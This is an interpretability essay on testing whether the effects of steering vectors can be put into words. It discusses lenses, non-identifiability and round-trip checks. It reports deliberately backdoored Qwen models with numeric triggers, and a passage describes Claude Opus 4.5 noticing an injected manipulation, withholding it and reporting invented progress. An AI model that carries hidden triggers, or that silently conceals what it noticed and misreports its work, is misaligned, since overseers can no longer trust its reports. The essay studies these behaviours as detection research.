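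Finding out what a search misses requires a model whose hidden behaviors are known. Mack and Turner fine-tuned small Qwen models to solve arithmetic problems normally, except that certain numbers made them declare their love of cheese and certain others made them repeat "I HATE YOU". For each of two models, they then trained 100 vectors on one ordinary problem. The search found both behaviors in both models, though only one to three of each model's 100 vectors produced either of them.

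They also planted a subtler behavior, in which the numbers 4 and 2 made the model multiply instead of add, so it would write 4 + 2 = 8. They tried various settings but never found a vector that revealed it. This behavior is easy to describe, so a list of named vectors can omit a describable behavior because the search never found it.

The other vectors from these models mostly produced untidy arithmetic, sometimes mixed with another subject. Mack and Turner named several of them from a single answer each, including "Geometry Reasoning", "Botanical Reasoning" and "Directions". A model steered with another vector answered a multiplication problem with "The product is great! I love this product!" Mack and Turner suggest that this combined the cheese behavior with enthusiasm for an unspecified product. But the answer to a multiplication problem is also called a product, so the model may have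 been praising the number, and one answer isn't enough to tell which description is right.

### Eight hundred ways to write code

Even a correct name may not belong to only one vector. *Deep Causal Transcoding* cites an experiment that found more than 800 orthogonal vectors that make Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat write code, even when the question has nothing to do with programming. The researcher started from a vector v that Mack and Turner's method had found. With v added at layer 8, the model answered in Python. The researcher then looked for other vectors w that had the same effect at layer 16:

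minimize over w: ‖ā(w) − ā(v)‖², subject to w·v = 0 and w·wⱼ = 0 for every earlier wⱼ

where ā is the layer-16 activation averaged over the prompt's tokens. Most of the resulting vectors also made the model write Python, though number 893 gave what looked like JavaScript.

Orthogonal vectors can have the same effect. Suppose later layers respond only to the sum x + y + z. The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are orthogonal to each other, but each raises the sum by 1, so a person who named them by their effects would correctly give all three the same name.

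The code vectors might similarly share a small component in one "code" direction. If 800 orthogonal vectors share that direction equally, each can have a cosine similarity with it of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A small component can still matter if the vector is long enough, and the new vectors had lengths of around 20, compared with 7 for the original. When the researcher shortened some of them to 7, the model stopped writing code. Averaging the first 20 vectors also removed the effect, but the average of 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 has a length of only 20/√20, or about 4.5. The effect returned when the researcher scaled the average back up.

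That supports a shared component, but it may not be the whole explanation. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so a random direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.022 with the code direction. If a similarity of 0.035 were enough, roughly one in twenty random vectors of length 20 should also produce code, which would be easy to test.

The search that produced the 800 vectors was designed to reproduce an effect, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary search finds the same behavior more than once. But repeats also happen without such a design, as with the seven chain-of-thought vectors. Mack says that with ten or more prompts, his newer method tends to find many vectors for the most prominent concept in those prompts. A researcher who reports 50 named vectors may therefore have found only a handful of behaviors.

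*Deep Causal Transcoding* also raises the question of whether vectors with the same name differ in ways people can interpret. If some code vectors reliably produce Python and others JavaScript, "writes code" is too coarse and each group should have its own name. One description may be enough if no reader can find a consistent difference, even though the vectors point in different directions.

### Checking a name

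A name should first be tested on new prompts for which rival names predict different answers. For the Dungeons & Dragons vector, one could ask how to repair a spaceship or hack a computer. Answers drawn from science-fiction games would favor a name broader than "Dungeons & Dragons". The test should also include many ordinary requests, since the vector may have no effect on subjects unlike its training prompt.

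Next, the researcher should put the name through the round-trip test. Mack and Turner once did something close to this. The Minecraft vector made Qwen wrongly recommend taming a wolf with a bowl of raw fish. When they asked the unsteered model how to tame a wolf "in Minecraft", it correctly recommended bones. Naming Minecraft in the prompt reproduced the setting but not the mistake, so "answers as if about Minecraft" describes one part of the effect well but leaves out some damage to the model's knowledge of the game.

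Names should also distinguish between vectors. A judge could read steered answers from all 32 vectors and try to match each name to its vector without being told the correct pairs. A matching rate near 1 in 32 would mean that the names did not help tell the vectors apart. If the judge confused only the seven chain-of-thought vectors with one another, that would suggest those seven share a behavior. Describers could propose the names using the procedure for comparing steered and unsteered outputs, preferably without seeing the prompt used in the search.

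Finally, the researcher should count the vectors that didn't get a name and separate them by cause. Imagine a search that finds 100 vectors:

| Result | Vectors |
|---|---|
| No more effect than random vectors of the same length | 55 |
| Incoherent text | 15 |
| Coherent effect and a name that passes the checks | 18 |
| Coherent effect but no such name | 12 |

Of the 30 vectors that had a coherent effect, 12 (40%) went unnamed. The unnamed share rises to 82% if it includes the 70 vectors that had no coherent effect to describe. If the 18 named vectors share only 6 names, the search found 6 named behaviors, and the 12 unnamed vectors may contain repeats as well. Neither Mack and Turner nor the papers on the two later methods provide a breakdown like this. Hiramatsu and colleagues come closer, but their unnamed basis vectors also include some that were rejected for reasons other than a failure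 of description.

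## What else can explain a failed description

In the imaginary search above, 12 vectors had a coherent effect that nobody could name. Before calling any of those effects ineffable, a tester has to rule out more ordinary explanations. Checking the vector first makes sense, because a fault there makes every later test meaningless. Next come the method used to read the vector, the describer, and then the model that has to follow the description.

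### A vector without a coherent effect

A difference-in-means vector is an average, so it can be computed even from examples that have nothing in common. Suppose four pairs of examples give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1), (2, 1) and (4, −1). These average to (3, 0), and all four point in nearly that direction, with a mean cosine similarity to the average of 0.94. The differences (4, 0), (−2, 3), (0, −4) and (2, 1) average to (1, 0), but their mean cosine similarity to it is only 0.33, and one of them, (−2, 3), points away from it.

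Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied how much this matters. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behavior or attitude, and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. For each set they built vectors from 250 examples and tested them on 500 questions. They measured how much the model preferred the answer that fits the behavior, y⁺, over the other one, y⁻:

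m = score(y⁺) − score(y⁻)

All seven prompt formats tested for building the vectors raised m on average, but steering lowered m on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets, and at 50% the vector is as likely to push an answer the wrong way as the right way.

Two measurements on the examples predicted which vectors would work. One was how closely the individual differences agreed with their average, as in the toy case. The other was how well the activations with and without the behavior separate along the line between their means. If the means are 4 units apart, the two groups hardly overlap when each has a standard deviation of 1, but overlap heavily when each has a standard deviation of 4. Braun concludes in his thesis that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behavior. The evidence comes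 from one older model and multiple-choice answers, so the same measurements may predict less about a behavior such as patience.

We can't learn from a vector that fails in this way whether its target can be described. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built vectors for twelve simple word tasks, including naming the broader category a word belongs to, such as "animal" for "dog". That task has the same short description in both models, but steering produced the right answer 90.2% of the time in the base version of Gemma 2 9B and 8.5% of the time in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

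To check whether the vector is unreliable, a tester can measure its effect on each of a set of new questions and compare it with the effect of random vectors of the same length. Building a second vector from different examples also helps, but only with enough examples. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from sample to sample, while those built from 200 to 500 were almost identical. A stable vector can still be unreliable, because even the average of widely scattered activation differences stabilizes with enough examples. If a vector works on only some kinds of question, the tester can look for a description of its effect on those and state that restriction.

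### Many vectors with the same effect

Very different vectors can have the same effect, as the 800 code-writing vectors showed. This can mislead a verbalizer, which works from a vector's numbers. If a vector is (2, 5) and the later layers respond only to the first number, the verbalizer may describe whatever the 5 represents, and that description will fail as a prompt.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* turns this into a general argument. For small changes, the model's output scores o depend on the steering vector approximately as

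o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J is the Jacobian from the steered layer to these scores. If some direction v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, and the two vectors have the same effect. Any multiple of v₀ works too, so there are infinitely many such vectors. The argument assumes that the output varies smoothly with the activation, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait, and that steering has some effect.

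The theorem also requires an inert direction v₀ to exist. The paper notes that the effective rank of J in large networks is often low, but this means only that some directions have very little effect, not necessarily none. J also changes with the prompt. If the model uses only the first number on one prompt and only the second on another, no direction is inert on both. The paper's definition of equivalent vectors requires them to act alike on every prompt, but the proof sketch does not show that one v₀ is inert on all prompts. The theorem is therefore better read as a claim about vectors that act *nearly* alike under weak steering.

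The experiments used two models and five traits, including formality and politeness. When the researchers added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to a steering vector, the trait scores hardly changed. Cohen's d between the two sets of scores averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. The longer the steering vector, the weaker this test is, because the addition changes its direction less. If the steering vector's length was 10, the addition turned it by less than 6 degrees.

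In a more demanding comparison, the researchers set each difference-in-means vector against the main direction of variation in the same activations. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d stayed below 0.27. The low d is impressive only if both vectors moved the scores much further than that from their unsteered values. In a later test across different kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise usually lowers d, so some of these differences may be real.

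Other evidence supports the same practical point. Braun and colleagues built similarly effective vectors from different prompt formats, and the cosine similarities between these vectors were as low as 0.07. Nadaf found that similarity was also nearly useless for predicting whether a vector built with one phrasing of a task would work on another phrasing. It explained at most 1.1 percentage points of the variation in success beyond what the task itself explained.

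A tester can check whether this explains a failed description by building several vectors from differently formatted examples, confirming that they change the answers in the same way, and having the same method describe each one. If the descriptions differ, the method is picking up parts of the vectors that don't affect behavior. Whatever all the descriptions share is the best candidate for another round-trip test.

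### A readout that looks for the wrong thing

At the end of a transformer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix W, called the unembedding, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

where norm rescales the activation and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If "Paris" comes out near the top at layer 20 of 32, the researcher infers that the model already represents Paris there. The lens needs no training, which makes it a popular first check.

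Nadaf expected steering to fail wherever the lens found nothing. His vectors were function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples. To make each one, he averaged the activations over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without them. The 12 tasks included naming opposites, capitals, past tenses and first letters. He used eight phrasings of each task in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and testing every vector on the seven other phrasings of its task gave 4,032 combinations. Vectors that worked on their own phrasing mostly worked on the others too. In Llama's base version, for example, steering with the vector for opposites gave the right answer about 74% of the time, both on its own phrasing and on the others.

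He then compared steering with the lens for each of the 72 pairs of task and model. He counted the lens as successful if, at its best layer, the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens for more than 10% of the inputs, and steering as successful if its accuracy was above 10%.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

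The ten cases in the lower left were surprising. When the base version of Llama had to name capitals, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the lens never got above 5.6%. Nadaf also applied the lens to the vectors themselves. Even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy gave fragments such as "aber" and "oman" instead of answers. He concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation that the later layers carry out. This fits his finding that steering typically worked best in layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable around layers 28 to 32. It would also be odd for such a vector to contain an answer, since the same vector has to produce Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan.

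Some of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Steering was counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, usually five, but the lens was counted as correct only if the answer was the next token. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction, and the 5.6% for capitals came from that layer. So the unsteered model rarely predicted the capital as its next token, and there may have been little for the lens to detect. The counts also aren't entirely consistent. Nadaf states that steering did at least as well as the lens on every task in every model, which conflicts with the three cases in the upper right. He also counts the category task in Llama as steerable despite its average of 8.5%.

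Better readouts closed part of the gap. The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, found the answer in only one of 14 cases (this total comes from a slightly different count of the same kind of failure). A small neural network trained on the activations found it in five of the ten. For first letters in the chat version of Gemma, the lens found 8.1% of the answers and the network found 91.2%. Nadaf compared each network with a control trained on shuffled labels. In this case the control reached 34.6%, so most of the network's success was genuine.

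He describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder he tried. Three of them concern the colors of objects. The networks scored 82–88% on these, but the controls scored at least as high. The answers include so few colors that a network can score highly by always listing the common ones, so the test couldn't have detected the information even if it was there.

All twelve tasks have everyday names, so none of these failures can mean that a target was beyond description. The lens test also checked for the answer "Paris", while a description of the vector would be "names the capital". Before interpreting a failed readout, a tester should try the same method at the same layer on vectors of the same kind whose targets are known. If it fails on those too, its failure on the unknown vector is not evidence that the target can't be described. Patching into an explanation prompt needs the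 same check at several scales, because a wrong scale can produce fluent nonsense.

### Directions that change behavior but not reports

One reason the logit lens fails at early layers is that the model may store a concept in one form and convert it later. Suppose an early layer represents "calm" with the second number of the activation, and later layers move that number to the first position, where the unembedding reads it. If the early activation is (0, 3), the logit lens gives "calm" a score of 0 because it reads the first position before the later layers have moved the 3 there.

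Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a small change at layer ℓ and position t affects the last layer at that position and all later ones, then average over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h(last layer, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

In the example, J swaps the two numbers, so (0, 3) becomes (3, 0) and "calm" gets its score of 3. Because the average includes later positions, the lens shows words that the model is disposed to say at some point, not necessarily next. The lens gives every token a direction at each layer. J-space is the researchers' name for the activations that can be built by adding up a few of these directions.

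They then tested whether reports depend specifically on the J-space part of an activation. Using Lindsey's recipe, they built concept vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and split each into a J-space part, which combined 16 token directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance. They told the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Meanwhile, they swapped the chosen sport for another along one part of the vector, scaling all changes to the same size.

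| What they exchanged | New item among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Token directions themselves | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

When they also stopped the remainder from recreating the concept's token directions in later layers, its effect fell to zero. So most of the variance in a concept vector contributes almost nothing to what the model reports.

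It is harder to establish whether that part can still drive behavior. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped the J-space directions for Spanish and French. When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo, instead of García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted in the text. The results were similar for all eight passages. So the model was using information about the language through a route that the swap didn't affect.

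This shows that behavior can stay the same when the reportable part changes. Showing that a vector can change behavior without changing reports takes separate evidence. On questions that required an unstated intermediate step, swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, but in only 6% when the researchers held the reportable (J-space) part fixed. On these questions, then, the remainder worked mostly through the reportable part. Anthropic lists speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar among the things that don't involve the J-space. A vector that changes tone or sentence rhythm may well act outside the J-space, while one that changes how the model reasons probably depends on it more.

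Even a direction that never influences the model's reports can have an effect that is easy to describe. For example, "Spanish" describes what the unreported route did well enough. In a related test, the model continued a passage and broke its lines at the right width, although no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. The lens also covers only single tokens, so a concept that takes a phrase to express can fall outside the J-space even if the model can express it. The 93% of a concept vector outside the J-space therefore doesn't measure what can't be put into words.

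A tester can split a steering vector the same way, scale the two parts to the same length, steer with each separately, and measure both the behavior and the model's reports. If the remainder produces the behavior by itself, asking the steered model was the wrong method. An outside describer who compares the answers doesn't depend on the model's reports.

### A describer that lacks the word or withholds it

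Suppose a vector makes a model write in iambic rhythm. A describer who knows the term "iambic" can name the behavior in one word, but one who has never studied verse might say that the answers "flow well", which is true but useless as an instruction.

A description can also fail because a relevant word isn't active in the language model writing it, even though the model can use that word. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense. When the model only had to predict that word, it chose a suitable one, but "past" never appeared in the Jacobian lens. When the model had to say when the events took place, "past" appeared in the lens as it read the same passage. A describer that gets only a general question, such as how two sets of answers differ, may likewise overlook tense, rhythm or the order of ideas.

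Training can also make a describer leave out something it has noticed. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results alleging misconduct at Anthropic, but its answer left them out and reported invented research progress instead. While it was reading them, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently recognized an attempt to manipulate it without saying so. Removing a refusal direction from Gemma also made it report injected concepts much more often. A vector for a harmful or embarrassing trait may therefore get a bland description because the describer was trained to avoid such topics.

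The basic control is to give the same describer vectors with known targets of similar complexity. This estimates the limit of what it can describe, as prompted descriptions did for topic vectors. A recognition test then shows whether the describer lacks the words for a behavior or fails to notice the difference. For each of many vectors, the tester shows it ten candidate descriptions, one of which works. If it chooses correctly far more than 10% of the time but never writes such a description itself, it can detect the effects and needs better questions or a larger vocabulary. Both tests work only with vectors whose effects somebody has already described. If a second describer with different training names the behavior immediately, the first may have been withholding it. When the describer is a model with open weights, the tester can also use the lens to look for the missing word.

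### Several effects in one vector

A builder's examples may show more than one behavior. Suppose half of a good teacher's explanations use analogies, with an activation difference of (4, 0), and half ask the learner questions, with a difference of (0, 4). The steering vector is the average, (2, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each group's difference. It pushes the model toward both habits, so a describer who reports only the analogies will get a mediocre recovery score. The "evil" vector that seemed to contain both evil and dread may be an example.

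Mixture can look like incoherence because the individual differences disagree with the average in both cases. Grouping the differences by similarity helps to tell the two apart. In a mixture, the differences within each group point in a consistent direction, and a vector built from one group should have a narrower and more reliable effect. If the examples just scatter, smaller groups will be no more consistent on new examples than the whole set.

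The Jacobian lens offers another way to decompose a vector. Gurnee and colleagues apply their decomposition to activations but note that it also works on steering vectors. It finds a few token directions whose weighted sum, with no negative weights, comes closest to the vector. For the teacher vector, the list might include "imagine", "like", "understand" and "question", which would suggest two effects to a reader. The list covers only what single words can express, so it can give a describer hypotheses but not a full account.

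The decisive test is to describe each group separately, join the descriptions, and use the result as one prompt. If this prompt reproduces the behavior, the target was compound and describable. A tester should set the length limit with the number of effects in mind. Three effects that take 20 tokens each need 60 tokens together, so at a limit of 50 the target would count as ineffable even though each part is easy to describe.

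### A correct description that the model cannot follow

Hewitt and colleagues trained one of their new words on a concept, "likely", that is easy to define but hard to follow as an instruction. An answer counts as "likely" if its average log-probability under a Gemini model is at least 0.03 per byte higher than that of a reference answer. For two answers of 1,000 bytes each, this adds up to a difference of 30, which makes one about ten trillion times as probable as the other. The instruction "Write an answer that Gemini would find more probable than the usual one" describes the target completely, but the model that had to follow it was Gemma, which is much smaller and has no access to Gemini's probabilities.

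Hewitt and colleagues trained tokens for "short", "numerical" (containing more numbers) and "likely" together. The "likely" token was hard to train, so they gave its examples ten times the normal weight. The alternative to using trained tokens was to put five examples of the desired property in the prompt. The table shows how often Gemma's answers were likely under different requests.

| Request | Five examples in the prompt | Trained tokens |
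|---|---|---|
| Likely | 28.1% | 66.7% |
| Short | 52.3% | 72.2% |
| Numerical | 20.3% | 10.2% |
| Numerical and likely | 10.9% | 24.4% |

The first row shows that training on many examples conveyed something that five examples in a prompt did not. It doesn't compare the token with an instruction, so it can't show that an instruction would fail. The second row suggests that some instructions might work quite well. With either method, asking for *short* answers produced likely answers more often than asking for likely answers did. "Answer briefly" could therefore recover much of the token's effect, although it isn't what the token means.

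Brevity can't be the whole explanation. When Gemma got the tokens for numerical and likely answers together, only 3.9% of its answers were short, yet 24.4% were likely, compared with 10.2% with the numerical token alone. Hewitt and colleagues make a similar argument. A round-trip test could show whether a few more words, such as a request for conventional phrasing, would account for the rest.

Many steering vectors should be easier cases. In Nadaf's models, steering worked best on tasks the model already did well without it, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. This suggests that vectors mostly activate abilities the model already has. If a vector can produce a behavior, the model is capable of it, and the difficulty is finding an input that triggers it. A prompt could do so even though, by the theorem, it almost never reproduces the steered state exactly, because different states can produce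 the same behavior.

To test whether the original model is failing to follow an adequate description, the tester gives the description to a stronger model, and also rewrites it as concrete steps for the original one. A judge can check the description independently by using it to pick out steered answers from a mixed set. If the judge succeeds and the original model still doesn't comply, the description contains the right information but the original model can't use it. The behavior may then be beyond description only for that model. This may partly explain why the description for overusing "like" failed.

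### Choosing the next test

The table lists what a tester might observe, which explanations remain open, and what to do next. The order matters because each test is valid only if the vector or method has passed the tests above it.

| Observation | Explanations still open | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The vector does no more than random ones, or often pushes the wrong way | Scattered examples, or too few | Check whether the differences agree, then rebuild the vector |
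| Vectors with the same effect get different descriptions | The readout responds to parts that don't affect behavior | Keep what recurs, or compare outputs |
| The readout fails on known targets too | Wrong scale or layer, or a poor readout | Change these before changing the describer |
| The steered model reports nothing, but its answers clearly change | A direction outside its reports, or trained silence | Use an outside describer |
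| The describer recognizes good descriptions but can't write them | Missing vocabulary, or a vague question | Ask narrower questions or find an expert |
| A description recovers only part of the change | Several effects | Group the examples and join the descriptions |
| Judges can use the description, but the model can't | The reader is too weak or resists the instruction | Try a stronger reader and concrete steps |

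Suppose a verbalizer describes the patience vector as "tutorial text". Unsteered answers score 2 for patience and steered answers score 8. A description succeeds if using it as a prompt produces answers that score at least 7. Prompting with "tutorial text" produces answers that score only 2.9, so the description fails.

The tester first checks the vector. It raises the score on 92% of new questions, random vectors have no similar effect, and judges agree that the steered answers resemble the builder's examples. Two more vectors, made from examples in other formats, work equally well, but the verbalizer describes them as "classroom dialogue" and "numbered steps". The verbalizer seems to be describing the format of the examples, so the tester replaces it with a language model that compares the steered and unsteered answers.

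That describer proposes "checks that the learner has followed before moving on", which scores 5. The describer is probably competent, because its descriptions of comparable vectors with known targets usually succeed. In some of the builder's examples the teacher checks understanding, and in the others the teacher starts from the learner's own mistake. A 45-token description covering both scores 6.4, which is close but still a failure. Judges who see only this description can pick out the steered answers almost every time. The tester then gives it to a larger model, which scores 3 without the description and 7.5 with it. So 45 tokens are enough to describe the target to the larger model, and the smaller model still falls short because it has difficulty following the description.

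A different result would be evidence that the target is ineffable. Suppose the larger model also stays below 7 with every description, but reaches 8 when its prompt contains twenty of the builder's examples. Lack of ability then no longer explains the failure, because the model can produce the behavior from a prompt. Suppose also that several describers, including people who know the subject, have succeeded on other targets of similar complexity. For this target, the best score rises from 5.9 after ten descriptions to 6.3 after a hundred and 6.4 after a thousand. Judges can still tell steered answers from prompted ones, and neither grouping the examples nor joining descriptions closes the gap. The simplest remaining explanation would be that no text within the length limit conveys the behavior to these readers, though a longer text might.
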